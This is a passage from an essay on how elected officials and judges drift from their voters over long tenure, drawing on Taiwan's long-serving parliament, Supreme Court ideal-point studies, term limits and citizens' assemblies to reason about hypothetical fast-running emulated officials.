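The case for the old members rested on the claim to represent all of China. The 1973 Taiwan Review article described Taiwan as holding democratic rule "in trust for the 700 million people of the mainland". On this view, mainland voters had no free elections under Communist rule, so the members they chose in 1947 and 1948 were the last people with any right to speak for them. A parliament elected only in Taiwan would have represented only Taiwan, and electing one would have come close to conceding that the mainland was lost.

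Anyone who accepted the claim to the mainland had reason to take this seriously. But a trustee normally answers to someone, and the people these members officially represented couldn't dismiss them or even complain. The Grand Justices had the power to set a limit but took 36 years to do it.

Critics in Taiwan based their case on the people who lived there. In 1959 the legislator Lee Wan-chu argued that Taiwan supplied all the republic's resources and deserved more representation, and he called for new elections. The activist Shih Ming-te reportedly coined the mocking name "10,000 year congress" in 1978. The Taiwan Review's *Point of Order* (1999) reports that many residents saw the legislators as "old thieves" elected by a distant constituency, and that some legislators arrived at meetings on hospital gurneys.

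The government lifted martial law in 1987, but the same Assembly was still due to choose the president in 1990. That year students in the Wild Lily movement protested and demanded that the Assembly be dissolved, but on 21 March it elected Lee Teng-hui with 641 of 668 votes.

A few weeks later, 26 legislators asked the justices to reconsider. One of them, Chen Shui-bian, was born in 1950, two years after the original election, so he must have won his seat in a supplementary election. The petition, which the Judicial Yuan's *司法院釋字第二六一號解釋* (1990) reprints, arose from a review of the budget for the old members' retirement pay. Its signatories argued that the emergency of 1949 had passed and that people must be able to express trust or distrust in their representatives at short, regular intervals. They read Article 28 as a way to avoid a gap between two Assemblies. The Legislative Yuan approved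 the petition, so the few members with recent mandates, who could not have outvoted the rest in the 1970s, eventually got the question to court.

The Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 261* (21 June 1990) called periodic elections "a sine qua non to reflect the will of the people". The justices left Interpretation 31 in place but said it had never been meant to let members serve indefinitely. Members who could not do the job, or often failed to, had to leave at once, and the others who had never been re-elected had to leave by 31 December 1991.

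Justice Li Chih-peng dissented because he thought the earlier ruling let members leave only when successors were ready. He wanted an election as soon as possible, with the old members serving until the day before the new ones reported. He also wanted to remove anyone who missed half the days of a session. Both he and the majority wanted a new parliament, but his plan would still have tied the old members' departure to an election. The majority set a date by which they had to leave, whether or not the government had organized an election by then.

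On 21 December 1991 voters elected 325 new delegates to the National Assembly, who would sit with 80 members elected in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taiwan to Rejuvenate Assembly*. The newspaper described the rest of the outgoing Assembly as chosen on the mainland in 1947, but some had been elected in Taiwan in 1969, also with indefinite tenure. All the members with indefinite tenure retired by the end of the month. Voters elected a full Legislative Yuan a year later.

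### What the members knew, whom they served and what they wanted

The members' knowledge of their constituencies must have become badly out of date. In 1960 the Assembly's secretariat told the justices that it had not known for more than ten years whether the delegates left on the mainland were alive. If the government couldn't find out what had happened to its own politicians, members were unlikely to know what a farmer in Sichuan thought about land or taxes. Yet in a resolution of December 1965, delegates still told Chiang that millions on the mainland were longing for government troops to deliver them, and urged him to run again "on behalf of the whole population". Some mainlanders surely felt that way, but the delegates could not find out how many.

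The original electorate was also dying out. If the voting age in 1947 was 20, as it was later in Taiwan, the youngest person who voted for the Assembly was 64 when it ended. The members could be faithful to the voters of 1947 and still represent very few of the people alive on the mainland in 1991. Of the four distances described earlier, this is the one between the electorate of election day and the electorate of today.

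The clearest evidence about loyalty comes from the Assembly's votes for president and vice president. In 1948 six candidates ran for vice president, and Li Tsung-jen needed four ballots to beat Sun Fo by 1,438 votes to 1,295. After the Assembly moved to Taiwan, presidents usually won with around 95% of the total listed. But delegates were less obedient when Chiang's name wasn't on the ballot. In 1966, the day after giving him 1,405 votes, they elected Yen Chia-kan vice president with only 782.

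Much of this was probably selection, because the delegates who reached Taiwan had mostly followed Chiang's government there, and the KMT had held an overwhelming majority from the start. Some of it may have been drift towards the leader. The members also shared a growing interest in maintaining the claim to rule all of China, because once their terms had expired, only that claim justified their seats. A steady shared incentive of this kind produces directional drift, however many members a chamber has.

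The members' values are harder to trace, because the surviving votes and resolutions are public acts under an authoritarian government and may not show what people privately wanted. Their public position hardly changed. In the mid-1960s Chiang wanted to take an unchanged constitution back to the mainland, and in 1973 the government was still promising elections there once it had recovered the territory. Meanwhile a generation grew up in Taiwan with no memory of the mainland, and the United States recognized the Communist government in 1979. The growing distance between the members and the people around them seems to have come mostly from changes outside the parliament.

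### Where the comparison with a fast official holds

The Assembly sat for nearly 44 years on one general election. An emulated representative running 11 times faster than its voters would experience about as long in a single four-year term. Neither could expect its voters' verdict within a normal working life. A border separated the delegates from mainland voters, whereas the emulated representative's voters would respond too slowly. At a speed-up of 100, even a week-long consultation would take almost two subjective years. An official who found that too long to wait could easily start declaring what the voters want without asking them, as the delegates did.

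Remedies would be slow for the same reason. The justices ruled 79 days after the Legislative Yuan printed the petition, which is quick for a constitutional court, and then gave the old members about 18 months to leave. For an official running 100 times faster than a human, the ruling would take more than 21 years and the notice period would last about 153. If courts and legislatures stay at human speed, a fast official could remain in office for more than a subjective lifetime after everyone had agreed that it should go.

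The mainland went through decades of upheaval while the members were away, so their picture of it became false. A fast emulated official's picture of its district would instead stay mostly accurate but grow remote. In this respect, the parliament is more like an emulation that is stored for 40 years after scanning and then elected.

### Where it fails

The KMT, an authoritarian party, chose this arrangement and benefited from it. It could always have held elections among Taiwan's own residents, who voted for a provincial assembly from 1951 and for some members of the national parliament from 1969. Elections were impossible only for the electorate that the KMT insisted on, and that insistence kept Chiang in the presidency until his death in 1975. So the long tenure of these members is weak evidence that a legislature becomes permanent without anyone intending it.

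Running an emulated official faster than its voters would create the same gap between them, even if nobody had bad motives. But somebody would still choose the speed. In the early 1950s, keeping Taiwan's legislators in office beyond three years took repeated agreements and then a constitutional ruling. A government that controlled its emulated officials' speed could lengthen their terms, as they experience them, without changing the constitution or the election date.

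The Assembly's members also spent less time in their chamber than a fast official would. The Assembly met in full session for about five weeks every six years, and between sessions its members lived among ordinary people in Taiwan. Any effect of decades in a legislature should be stronger among members of the Legislative Yuan, which sat every year.

The Assembly lost more than half its members between 1960 and 1990, and the government gave those losses as one reason for holding supplementary elections. Each new group of members from Taiwan came in partly because old ones were dying. Emulated members would not die, so a chamber of them could keep its quorum for as long as its hardware ran, and a government that wanted to avoid elections would have no empty seats to explain.

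## Long-serving judges and legislators in the United States

Taiwan's delegates kept their seats because the ruling party needed them there, whereas U.S. Supreme Court justices keep theirs because the Constitution gives federal judges life tenure. Justices never face voters and almost never face removal. Members of the House of Representatives serve two-year terms and senators serve six-year terms, and most of them run again. If the prospect of another election keeps officials' positions from drifting, justices should drift more over their careers than members of Congress do.

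Researchers have found roughly that. But most of the evidence comes from votes, because nobody can inspect an official's views directly, and a vote depends on the question being decided as well as on what the official wants.

### How votes become a position on a scale

The easiest way to track a justice over time is to calculate the share of their votes each year that favour, say, people accused of crimes. *New Measurement Technologies*, a review of more recent methods, reports that Justice Robert Jackson privately thought this way of labelling judges "a rather naive standard". One problem is that the cases change from year to year.

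*On the perils of drawing inferences about Supreme Court justices* (Epstein, Quinn and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with an imaginary moderate justice. In her first year, lower courts have been excluding evidence because of flaws in search warrants, and she votes with the conservatives to let the evidence in. In her second year, lower courts have been approving searches without any warrant, and she votes with the liberals to stop them. She might side with defendants in one case in ten in the first year and nine in ten in the second, even though her opinion about searches has not changed.

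The political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn designed the *Martin-Quinn scores* to get around this. Their model places justices and cases on the same left-right line, where higher numbers are more conservative. It jointly estimates each justice's position in each annual term of the Court, called an *ideal point*, and a *cut point* for each case. Justices to the right of the cut point are more likely than not to vote conservatively. If three justices vote for the liberal outcome and six vote against it, the cut point probably lies between the third and fourth justices from the left. One case provides little evidence of where each justice stands, but many cases that split the Court in different places narrow down their positions.

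The method comes from exam marking, with justices in place of pupils and cases in place of questions. In an example from *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, a pupil whose ability is 2.4 units above a question's difficulty has a 92% chance of answering correctly. In that simple version of the model, a justice 2.4 units to the right of a case's cut point would have a 92% chance of voting conservatively.

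*Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) sets out the further assumptions needed to compare justices from different decades. Earl Warren never sat with Antonin Scalia, but both sat with William Brennan, so the model can place them on one scale through him. It also assumes that justices move smoothly from one term to the next. If the votes could be explained by all the justices moving equally far in the same direction, the model attributes the change to the cases instead.

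The scores have no fixed limits, but they run from about −6 for William Douglas, on the left, to about +4 for Clarence Thomas, on the right. Their standard deviation across all justices and terms is about 2. Martin and Quinn now publish estimates for every justice from the October 1937 term to the October 2024 term.

### How many justices moved

Epstein and colleagues applied the scores to the 26 justices who served ten or more terms between 1937 and 2005. In 2007 they looked for significant changes anywhere in a justice's career. In 2008 they compared each justice's first term with every later term, and counted the justice as having moved if more than half of the later terms differed significantly from the first.

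| Direction | Over the whole career (2007) | Compared with the first term (2008) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 12 | 11 |
| Right | 7 | 9 |
| Both ways | 3 | 2 |
| Roughly steady | 4 | 4 |

Each test found four steady justices, but only Frank Murphy and Potter Stewart were steady on both. Thomas barely moved over his career overall, yet he was more conservative in most later terms than in his first. Anthony Kennedy was classified in 2007 as moving left and in 2008 as steady. The share of justices who moved is therefore more reliable than the classification of any one justice.

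An earlier study by Epstein and others used simple yearly percentages of votes on civil liberties and found change in 9 of 16 long-serving justices. Martin and Quinn (2007), in *Assessing preference change on the US Supreme Court*, used their scores on 16 justices who had finished their careers and found significant change in 14. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because the earlier one covered only civil liberties. Still, the change remained after allowing for changes in the cases.

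Some justices moved a long way. Harry Blackmun, whom Richard Nixon appointed in 1970, scored 1.86 in his first term and averaged −0.19 over the rest of his career, a difference of about one standard deviation. William Rehnquist scored 4.22 in 1975, further right than Thomas was in 2004, and drifted left after he became chief justice in 1986. By his last term he was closer to Kennedy, near the centre, than to his own earlier position. Newspapers still described him as a reliable conservative, which he was, though a much less extreme one than before.

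The timing varied too. Warren and David Souter had turned sharply left by their second terms. Sandra Day O'Connor's scores stayed close to her first-term score for about ten terms, then moved slowly left for the rest of her 25 years on the Court.

Changes in a justice's views mattered most when the justice was near the middle of the Court. Scalia grew more conservative, but he started so far to the right that Epstein and colleagues think the shift changed few of his votes. O'Connor was probably the Court's median member in nine of her terms, so her position often decided the result. In 2003 she supplied the fifth vote to uphold the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan's law school. According to the model, she would probably have voted the other way if she had kept her early views.

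### Is there a common direction?

More justices moved left than right, but this is weak evidence that justices tend to drift left. In the 2007 count, 12 of the 19 justices who moved in a single direction went left. If a coin toss had decided each justice's direction, at least 12 would have gone left about 18% of the time. The 2008 count is almost even, with 11 going left and 9 going right.

Supreme Court justices have drifted both left and right, though observers have often thought they nearly always drift left. Harvard Law School's *Professor Hanson on the Supreme Court's drifters* (Hanson is a law professor, not the economist Robin Hanson) gives John Paul Stevens, O'Connor and Kennedy as examples of leftward drift. Early in Stevens's tenure, the Court's most conservative members supported his dissent in a well-known affirmative action case, but decades later he was its most consistently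 liberal member. Hugo Black, Felix Frankfurter and Byron White drifted right. Frankfurter arrived in the late 1930s slightly left of centre and finished as the second most conservative justice on the Court.

Epstein and colleagues list possible causes of drift among justices without testing them. Justices might follow public opinion or election results, or influence one another. Some commentators blame the "Greenhouse effect", in which justices move left to win the approval of Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the New York Times. Warren Burger's most liberal terms came while Jimmy Carter was president, and his most conservative ones overlapped with the Reagan years. This would fit with him adapting to the politicians around him.

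A representative who drifts by following public opinion stays close to the public while moving away from their own earlier views. Drifting to win a reporter's approval is closer to a change of loyalty, because the representative is now trying to please a new audience. If the causes of drift differ from one justice to the next, or change with each president, the movements of a group of justices would look largely random even though each had a reason.

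### How well the first years predict the later ones

Presidents choose justices partly to extend their influence beyond their time in office, so they care how long an appointee will keep voting as expected. Political scientists have measured nominees' reputations by rating editorials from four newspapers, two liberal and two conservative, written between each nomination and the Senate's vote. The ratings correlate at about 0.8 with the share of conservative votes that justices cast over their careers.

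The correlation between reputation and score is compatible with the finding that nearly everyone moved, because a justice can drift a long way and still be to the left or right of most colleagues. The correlation is also an average over a whole career. When Epstein and colleagues used the same ratings to predict scores for a single term, the typical error was 1.02 points in the first term and 1.40 in the tenth, about 37% higher. The average relationship between reputation and score hardly changed, but individual justices had scattered further around it. Random drift would produce the same pattern.

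First-year voting is also a poor guide to how a justice will vote later. The press nicknamed Blackmun and Burger the "Minnesota Twins" because they voted together so often, and after Souter's first year the head of the Democratic National Committee accused him of "loyalty to Republican extremism". Both descriptions turned out to be badly wrong as forecasts. Epstein and colleagues concluded that most justices will move from their first-term positions, but nobody can forecast in which direction.

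Drift would matter less if all justices retired after ten years, but those in the study served 21.4 years on average. In her first decade, O'Connor was very nearly the justice Reagan had wanted, and he would have had little reason to be disappointed if she had left then.

In *Mavericks, Moderates, or Drifters*, Chabot and Chabot (2011) recorded how every justice voted in 18,812 cases from 1838 to 1949 and combined this with existing data up to 2009. They found that just under half the justices sided mostly with appointees of the other party. They also found that a president's chance of appointing someone who would side with his own party's appointees was no better than even, and that a friendly Senate majority didn't noticeably improve it.

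Some of those justices had drifted, and the Chabots say the historical voting patterns are consistent with that. Others had probably disagreed with the president's party from the start. Salmon Chase had served in Abraham Lincoln's cabinet, but in 1870, as chief justice, he declared that administration's Legal Tender Act unconstitutional. His views may have changed, or he may have thought that a judge's duties differed from a cabinet member's. An emulation elected for what its original did in another job could disappoint voters in the same way before it had time to drift.

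### A changed judge, changed colleagues or changed cases

Ward Farnsworth, then a law professor at Boston University, responded to the 2007 study with a short article, *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices* (Farnsworth, 2007). He questioned how much we can learn about drift in particular from the scores. The writer of SCOTUSblog's *Academic Round-Up* noted that he had identified several important limitations. The writer thought it obvious that justices drift and found the scores useful, but doubted that they were the right way to measure drift.

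There is reason to doubt the model because it ignores what a case is about. If two cases split the justices the same way, it gives them the same cut point, even if one concerns police searches and the other taxes. In their 2008 article, Epstein and colleagues defended the method, arguing that it estimates cases and justices separately and so typically won't mistake a change in one for a change in the other.

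That answer works well if one left-right line describes the justices' disagreements. The colleagues of the imaginary moderate who switched from warrants to warrantless searches would be voting on the same cases, so the model could still place her between them. The answer works less well for a justice who is conservative on some subjects and liberal on others. Some analysts say that White was like this, supporting individual rights but usually siding with the police, and that his apparent movement to the right was an illusion. If the Court takes more criminal cases one year, a justice like White will vote with the conservatives more often and his score will rise, though he hasn't changed his mind.

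Greenhouse made a similar point about Souter's first term. An unusually high share of the cases concerned criminal law, the subject on which he most consistently agreed with Rehnquist. He therefore looked more conservative than he might have in an ordinary year, and some of his later move to the left may have reflected a return to a more typical mix of cases.

A justice's score can also move when a new member joins the Court. *Drift, Draft, or Drag*, a study that uses the Martin-Quinn scores, found that sitting justices often respond to a new member by moving in the opposite direction, so that the Court as a whole changes less. This was most common from 1938 to 1948 and from 1975 to 1995. Between those periods, justices tended to ignore the newcomer's influence or add to it. The researchers interpret the response as strategic. If they are right, a justice may vote more liberally to balance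 a conservative arrival even though the justice's own preferences have not changed.

Blackmun told a reporter in 1983 that he didn't think he had become more liberal, but many scholars disagree. His record on the death penalty is better evidence of whether he changed than his scores are, because the subject stayed the same. In 1972 he dissented when the Court struck down the existing death penalty laws. In 1994 he wrote that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death", and from then on he opposed every execution.

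Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in 1972 that he abhorred the death penalty but thought legislatures should decide whether to use it. In his 1994 opinion, he said that two decades of attempts to make the punishment fair had failed. His dislike of executions seems to have been constant, while his view of what courts could achieve changed with experience. Scores that record only votes would show this as a large move to the left, but an observer reading the opinions might reasonably call much of it learning.

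The scores can't reveal a shift that the whole Court makes together, because the model attributes shared movement to the cases. Suppose all nine justices became one point more conservative over ten years. Their scores would stay the same, and the liberal side would appear to have begun asking for more in the cases before them. If someone then joined the Court with the views the others had held ten years earlier, the newcomer would score one point more liberal than the rest. Researchers might describe the newcomer as unusually liberal, when it was the others who had moved.

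Later work hasn't settled how exact the scores are. *The efficacy of measuring judicial ideal points* argues that researchers often misapply exam-marking models to judges, and its revised estimates shift the positions of some justices and the Court's median. *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?* raises the more basic problem that scholars don't agree on what they mean by a judge's ideology, which nobody can observe directly.

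More years of data have also changed the picture of individual justices. In 2007, Kennedy's position seemed to have been flat since the early 1990s. Epstein, Martin and Quinn later found, in *Kennedy's Leftward Drift*, that after this apparent stability he had moved further left than O'Connor had by the time she retired.

### Members of Congress who expect to face voters again

Members of Congress seem to change their positions much less. In *Changing Minds? Not in Congress!* (2007), Keith Poole, a political scientist who helped develop the standard scores for congressional votes, concluded from members' records that they take up a consistent ideological position once elected and keep it. On this evidence, Congress shifts ideologically mainly when voters replace its members.

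Justices don't face elections, but other differences could also explain why they appear to drift more than legislators. The House has 435 members and the Court has nine, so replacing one colleague changes a justice's working group much more. The two sets of scores also rely on different assumptions about how people's positions can change. And party leaders influence which bills reach a vote in Congress, so legislators may face the same divisions year after year while justices decide new kinds of question.

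Even if members' votes are as steady as Poole found, their values may not be. A member might represent the same district for 30 years, stay in the same party and need the same sort of voters to win each primary. Those pressures could keep the member's votes constant even if the member privately came to disagree with half of them. From the votes alone, we couldn't distinguish this member from a colleague who had sincerely agreed with every vote.

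Members who switch parties allow a partial test, because the person is the same and the pressures change. Nolan McCarty, Poole and Howard Rosenthal found in *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress* (2001) that switchers' voting changed markedly, which suggests that part of a member's steady position comes from the party. But switchers have often been unhappy in their old party for some time, so their values may have changed before they switched.

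Estimates based on votes can also misplace legislators whose values are well known. The standard methods put Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, three of the most left-wing Democrats in the House, on the conservative side of their party. Members like them sometimes vote against their party's bills because the bills don't go far enough, and the methods treat those votes the same as votes by members who think the bills go too far. A legislator who moved a long way towards one extreme could therefore appear to be drifting towards the other.

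### Members in their last term

A legislator who has decided to retire no longer needs the district's support. If only the fear of losing the next election kept the legislator voting as the district wanted, the legislator's voting record should change in the final term. Economists call this change *shirking*.

John Lott and Stephen Bronars found in *Time Series Evidence on Shirking in the U.S. House of Representatives* (1993) that departing members voted much as they had before. They argued that voters tend to remove representatives who don't share their preferences, so those who survive long enough to retire mostly want what their districts want and don't need the threat of losing an election to vote that way.

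Lawrence Rothenberg and Mitchell Sanders disagreed in *Severing the Electoral Connection* (2000). They found that departing members shifted their positions and missed more votes. The missed votes are easier to explain, since someone looking for a new job has less reason to turn up. The shift in position is harder to explain with the sorting theory, because a member who truly agreed with the district should keep voting the same way.

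These results cover at most two years, in the case of a House member who announces a retirement at the start of the term. The member still has the same staff, party and friends, and perhaps hopes to lobby for the same interests. So even if votes didn't change in the last term, that would be weak evidence that values would hold for decades without elections. If Rothenberg and Sanders are right, some of the steadiness came from the incentive to win re-election and began to fade within months.

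Justices go longer without elections than retiring legislators do, and most of them drifted ideologically. But justices lack several influences that keep a retiring legislator's positions stable, including a party leadership and a home district, so we can't attribute the whole difference to elections.

### State legislators who must leave

In the early 1990s, many American states limited how long people could serve in the legislature, often to between six and twelve years in a chamber. Supporters hoped the limits would keep members from becoming professional politicians who lost touch with their districts. The limits therefore tested whether long service weakens the connection between representatives and voters.

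John Carey, Richard Niemi, Lynda Powell and Gary Moncrief surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and compared those with and without term limits. In *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006) they reported almost no difference in the kinds of people who won office. But contrary to what many supporters of limits expected, legislators who faced them paid less attention to their own districts and more to other concerns, such as the interests of the state as a whole. They called this a "Burkean shift", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who told his voters that he owed them his judgment and not his obedience.

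This makes sense if members look after voters because they expect to face them for many years. Shorter service may leave less time for drift but also weaken one of the forces that prevent it. Some people would welcome the result, since a member with less need to please the district may be more willing to vote for a fair budget. People who see a mandate as a duty to follow local opinion would consider it a loss.

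The survey also found that under term limits, governors and state agencies gained influence while committee chairs and majority party leaders lost it. Thad Kousser similarly found in *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (2005) that legislatures with limits bargained less effectively with governors over the budget and that their committees did less to shape bills. It takes years to learn how a state's hospital funding works, so if every member has to leave after eight years, the people who know most about it will be unelected agency officials, who have no such limit.

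So voters bear some of the harm from frequent replacement. Their newer representatives may be closer to them in outlook but are less able to get what voters want from the rest of the government.

### What transfers to centuries in office

An emulated representative running 100 times faster than its voters would be somewhere between a justice and a member of Congress. It would formally face re-election, but for most of a four-year term the next election would be centuries away in its own experience. The threat of losing would influence it about as much as a vote in the 2400s influences a politician today. It might still behave well because it agreed with its voters, as Lott and Bronars think retiring members do. But before the first such term, elections would have had little chance to remove representatives who didn't share their voters' views, because nobody would have seen how any of them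 behaved after 50 years in office.

The justices' record allows a rough guess at the speed of random drift. Between the first and tenth terms, the typical error in predicting a justice's position rose from 1.02 to 1.40 points. If independent random steps over those nine years caused the whole increase, each year's step was typically about 0.32 points. The square-root rule from the earlier illustration then gives:

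| Subjective years | Typical random drift on the justices' scale |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.6 points |
| 40 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points |
| 400 | 6.4 points |

After 40 years, which is one four-year term at a speed-up of 10, the typical official would have moved by one standard deviation of all the scores since 1937. After 400 years, the typical official would have moved almost two-thirds of the distance between Justices Douglas and Thomas.

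These numbers give only a sense of scale. The scores used in the estimate assume that justices can move a little each term, so part of the 0.32 may come from that assumption. The estimate also ignores any tendency for justices to return to earlier views or to move steadily in one direction.

The official's surroundings would also differ from a justice's. Over 20 or 30 years on the Court, a justice lives through several presidents, changes in the public mood and a series of new colleagues, and any of these may cause some of the change in the justice's views. An official at a speed-up of 100 would serve its whole term of 400 subjective years under one or two presidents, while the public mood barely changed. If justices' views change mainly because the country changes, a fast official might drift more slowly per subjective year than they do. If their views change because of colleagues and long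 reflection on the same problems, the official would have far more of both.

New members would be scarce too. Presidents appointed 36 justices in the seven decades after 1937, or about one every two years, and each arrival gave observers an outsider to compare the others with. A chamber of emulations elected together at a speed-up of 100 might go 400 subjective years without a newcomer. If its members all moved the same way, scores based on their votes wouldn't show it, so voters would need a measure that didn't depend on those votes. In *Measuring Political Preferences*, Epstein, Martin and Quinn (2023) distinguish measures based on information from before a judge has voted, such as the newspaper ratings, from measures based on the judge's own choices. For an emulated official, a state saved on election day could provide far richer information from before any votes.

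Experience in the state legislatures suggests that replacing officials often would cause its own problems. An official running at 100 times human speed would reach an eight-year limit, counted in subjective time, after 29 calendar days. Human civil servants, or emulated advisers with no term limit, would stay on and soon know far more about the work than the people voters had elected. If those advisers also ran fast, they could drift for centuries of subjective time in unelected jobs.

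## Citizens' assemblies, whose members change by learning

Harry Blackmun spent two decades on death penalty cases before he gave up on the death penalty. Nobody knows whether an ordinary American who had read the same cases for as long would have given up on it too. Over shorter periods, researchers can test similar questions directly. In a *citizens' assembly*, organizers pick members of the public at random, give them evidence and time to argue about it, and ask them for a recommendation. The members don't have to seek re-election or obey party whips, so if their views change, it's probably largely because of what they heard and discussed.

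### What a deliberative poll measures

The *deliberative poll* is the best measured of the formats similar to the citizens' assembly. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing it in the late 1980s and ran the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Bzdek's *Can deliberation save democracy?* (2026). Organizers survey a random sample of people before telling them anything, then send them briefing papers that a committee with opposing views has checked for balance. The participants usually spend a weekend together, alternating between small moderated groups and sessions where experts who disagree answer the groups' questions. At the end, they privately answer the same questionnaire again.

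People also change their minds in response to the news, so the organizers give both questionnaires to a control group that gets no papers and no discussion. If support for a policy rises 12 points among participants and 4 points among controls, the organizers attribute 8 points of the rise to the weekend.

One danger of group discussion is that people will push each other to extremes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this happens when like-minded people hear mostly one side's arguments and compare themselves with one another. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues expected their design to prevent this because it assigns people to groups at random, has moderators raise arguments on both sides, and avoids votes by a show of hands. A party's weekly meeting in parliament has none of these protections. An emulated official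 who spent a subjective century in such meetings would hear arguments under the conditions Sunstein worries about.

Fishkin and colleagues tested the design in Dallas in September 2019, at an event called America in One Room. They brought together 526 registered voters, 523 of whom finished, and surveyed 844 controls. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. Some of the largest changes were within one party:

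| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before they can apply to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Give every newborn a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The controls' views hardly changed. According to Fishkin, as Bzdek reports, participants changed their views because Republicans learned that undocumented immigrants pay taxes and commit few crimes, and Democrats learned what the bonds would cost. Participants didn't become more moderate on every issue. Republicans and Democrats ended slightly further apart on a Green New Deal, although the change was not statistically significant.

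Reading the briefing papers was probably not enough to cause these changes. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. So to learn what voters would think "given the same information" as an official, we also have to let them discuss it with people who disagree.

The sample is a possible weakness. According to Participedia, an online collection of public participation case studies, 2,741 people in the group selected for the event answered the first questionnaire, and organizers chose the 526 from those willing to come. People willing to fly to Dallas to discuss politics may be easier to persuade than people who are not. But participants and controls initially had nearly identical views about people who strongly disagreed with them, and similar scores on five of seven general political knowledge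 questions.

### What happens when participants go home

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later. On a left-right score combining the 26 most divisive proposals, participants had moved much of the way back. Deliberation had no clear lasting effect on their policy opinions compared with the controls.

The weekend did seem to change people in other ways. Participants followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than controls did and were more likely to know which party held each house of Congress. Just before the election, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points among controls. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend sparked an interest in politics that continued to affect participants after their new opinions had faded.

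They also expected the opinions to fade, since memories weaken and people return to their usual friends and news. They thought this didn't matter for consulting the public, because the useful answer is the one people give while the arguments are fresh.

A later poll found more lasting changes in opinion. Helena's *America in One Room*, a memo by an organization that helped run the projects, covers more than 500 people who discussed election rules online in groups moderated by software. Support for restoring voting rights to people leaving prison rose from 50% to 65%, and was still 58% three months later. Support for auditing a random sample of ballots rose from 57% to 64% and stayed there. The memo describes these changes as significant compared with a control group. The shorter gap before the follow-up may explain part of the difference from Dallas. The subject may too, because the Dallas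 participants went home to an unusually bitter presidential campaign.

Organizers still run these polls with controls. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, compares them with control groups of 273 and 67 people. If half of the 52 Coloradans support something, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so only a large change would stand out.

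The Dallas participants may have forgotten what they learned, or pressure from the group may have sustained their new opinions until they went home. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. An emulated official in a permanent chamber would never go home, so neither its memory of the arguments nor the group pressure would fade. If group pressure was the main cause, an official might lose some of its new opinions after a few months of living in its district, and it would be hard to count those opinions as learning.

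### British Columbia's vote on electoral reform

Two governments have let the whole electorate vote on an assembly's recommendations. British Columbia created its Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform in 2004. According to Participedia, 160 randomly selected residents met about every other weekend for a year. They studied electoral systems, held 50 public hearings, and received 1,603 written submissions.

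In October the members voted 123 to 31 for the single transferable vote (STV) over a system mixing local representatives with party lists. Under STV, voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. The members then voted 142 to 11 against keeping the existing system, in which each district elects whoever gets the most votes, and finally 146 to 7 to recommend STV to the province. They argued for it in *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), and the government arranged to send a copy to every household.

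As Ratner explains in *The BC Citizens' Assembly*, the proposal needed 60% of the vote to pass. It got just under 58% in May 2005, and support fell to 39% in a second vote in 2009.

In the assembly, 95% of members supported STV, compared with 58% of voters in a referendum a few months later and 39% in a second referendum four years after that, in 2009. The assembly had already dissolved, so changes in its members don't explain the fall between the referendums. The 2009 ballot was also worded differently, asking people to choose between the two systems by name, and public money paid for campaigns on both sides.

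The 37-point gap in 2005 is far too large to be sampling error. Members had spent a year studying a subject that most voters knew only from a pamphlet, so they may have understood something the voters didn't. They may also have become attached to a system they had chosen together. Either explanation would produce the same gap. Researchers could test them by giving a new random sample the same evidence and seeing whether its support also ended near 95%.

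Helena's poll is a rough comparison. Over a weekend, support for ranking candidates in congressional primaries rose from 44% to 53%. The Americans moved in the same direction as the Canadians but much less, though they had far less time and were considering a version of ranked voting with only one winner. This is mild evidence that some of the assembly's change came from learning, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained.

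### Ireland's vote on abortion

Since 1983, the Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution had given a foetus a right to life equal to its mother's. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 members, chaired by a judge, considered the subject over several weekends and voted in April 2017. According to The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions*, 87% voted against keeping the amendment as it stood. In the assembly's official results, 64% wanted abortion to be legal without restriction as to reason. Of those, 48% set the limit at 12 weeks of pregnancy, 44% set it at 22 weeks, and 8% wanted no limit.

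The Irish Times' *Assembly vote puts abortion issue back in politicians' hands* called the liberal result a surprise and predicted that members of parliament would be more cautious. But in May 2018, 66% of voters voted to replace the amendment with a clause letting parliament regulate abortion. The government had already published a plan to allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

| Question | Assembly | Voters |
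| --- | --- | --- |
| British Columbia: adopt STV | 95% | 58% in 2005, 39% in 2009 |
| Ireland: remove the existing amendment | 87% | 66% in 2018 |
| Ireland: allow abortion without restriction as to reason | 64% | no separate vote |

How closely the Irish assembly agreed with the public, as people often say it did, depends on which row we use. On the amendment, the assembly was 21 points more liberal than the voters. But Irish voters in 2018 knew which law would probably follow, so the assembly's 64% may be the fairer comparison, and it almost exactly matches the voters' 66%. About a third of the members also wanted to go past 12 weeks, which the referendum didn't offer. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time* reports that 91 ordinary members were at the voting weekend. A sample that size has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the close match may be partly luck.

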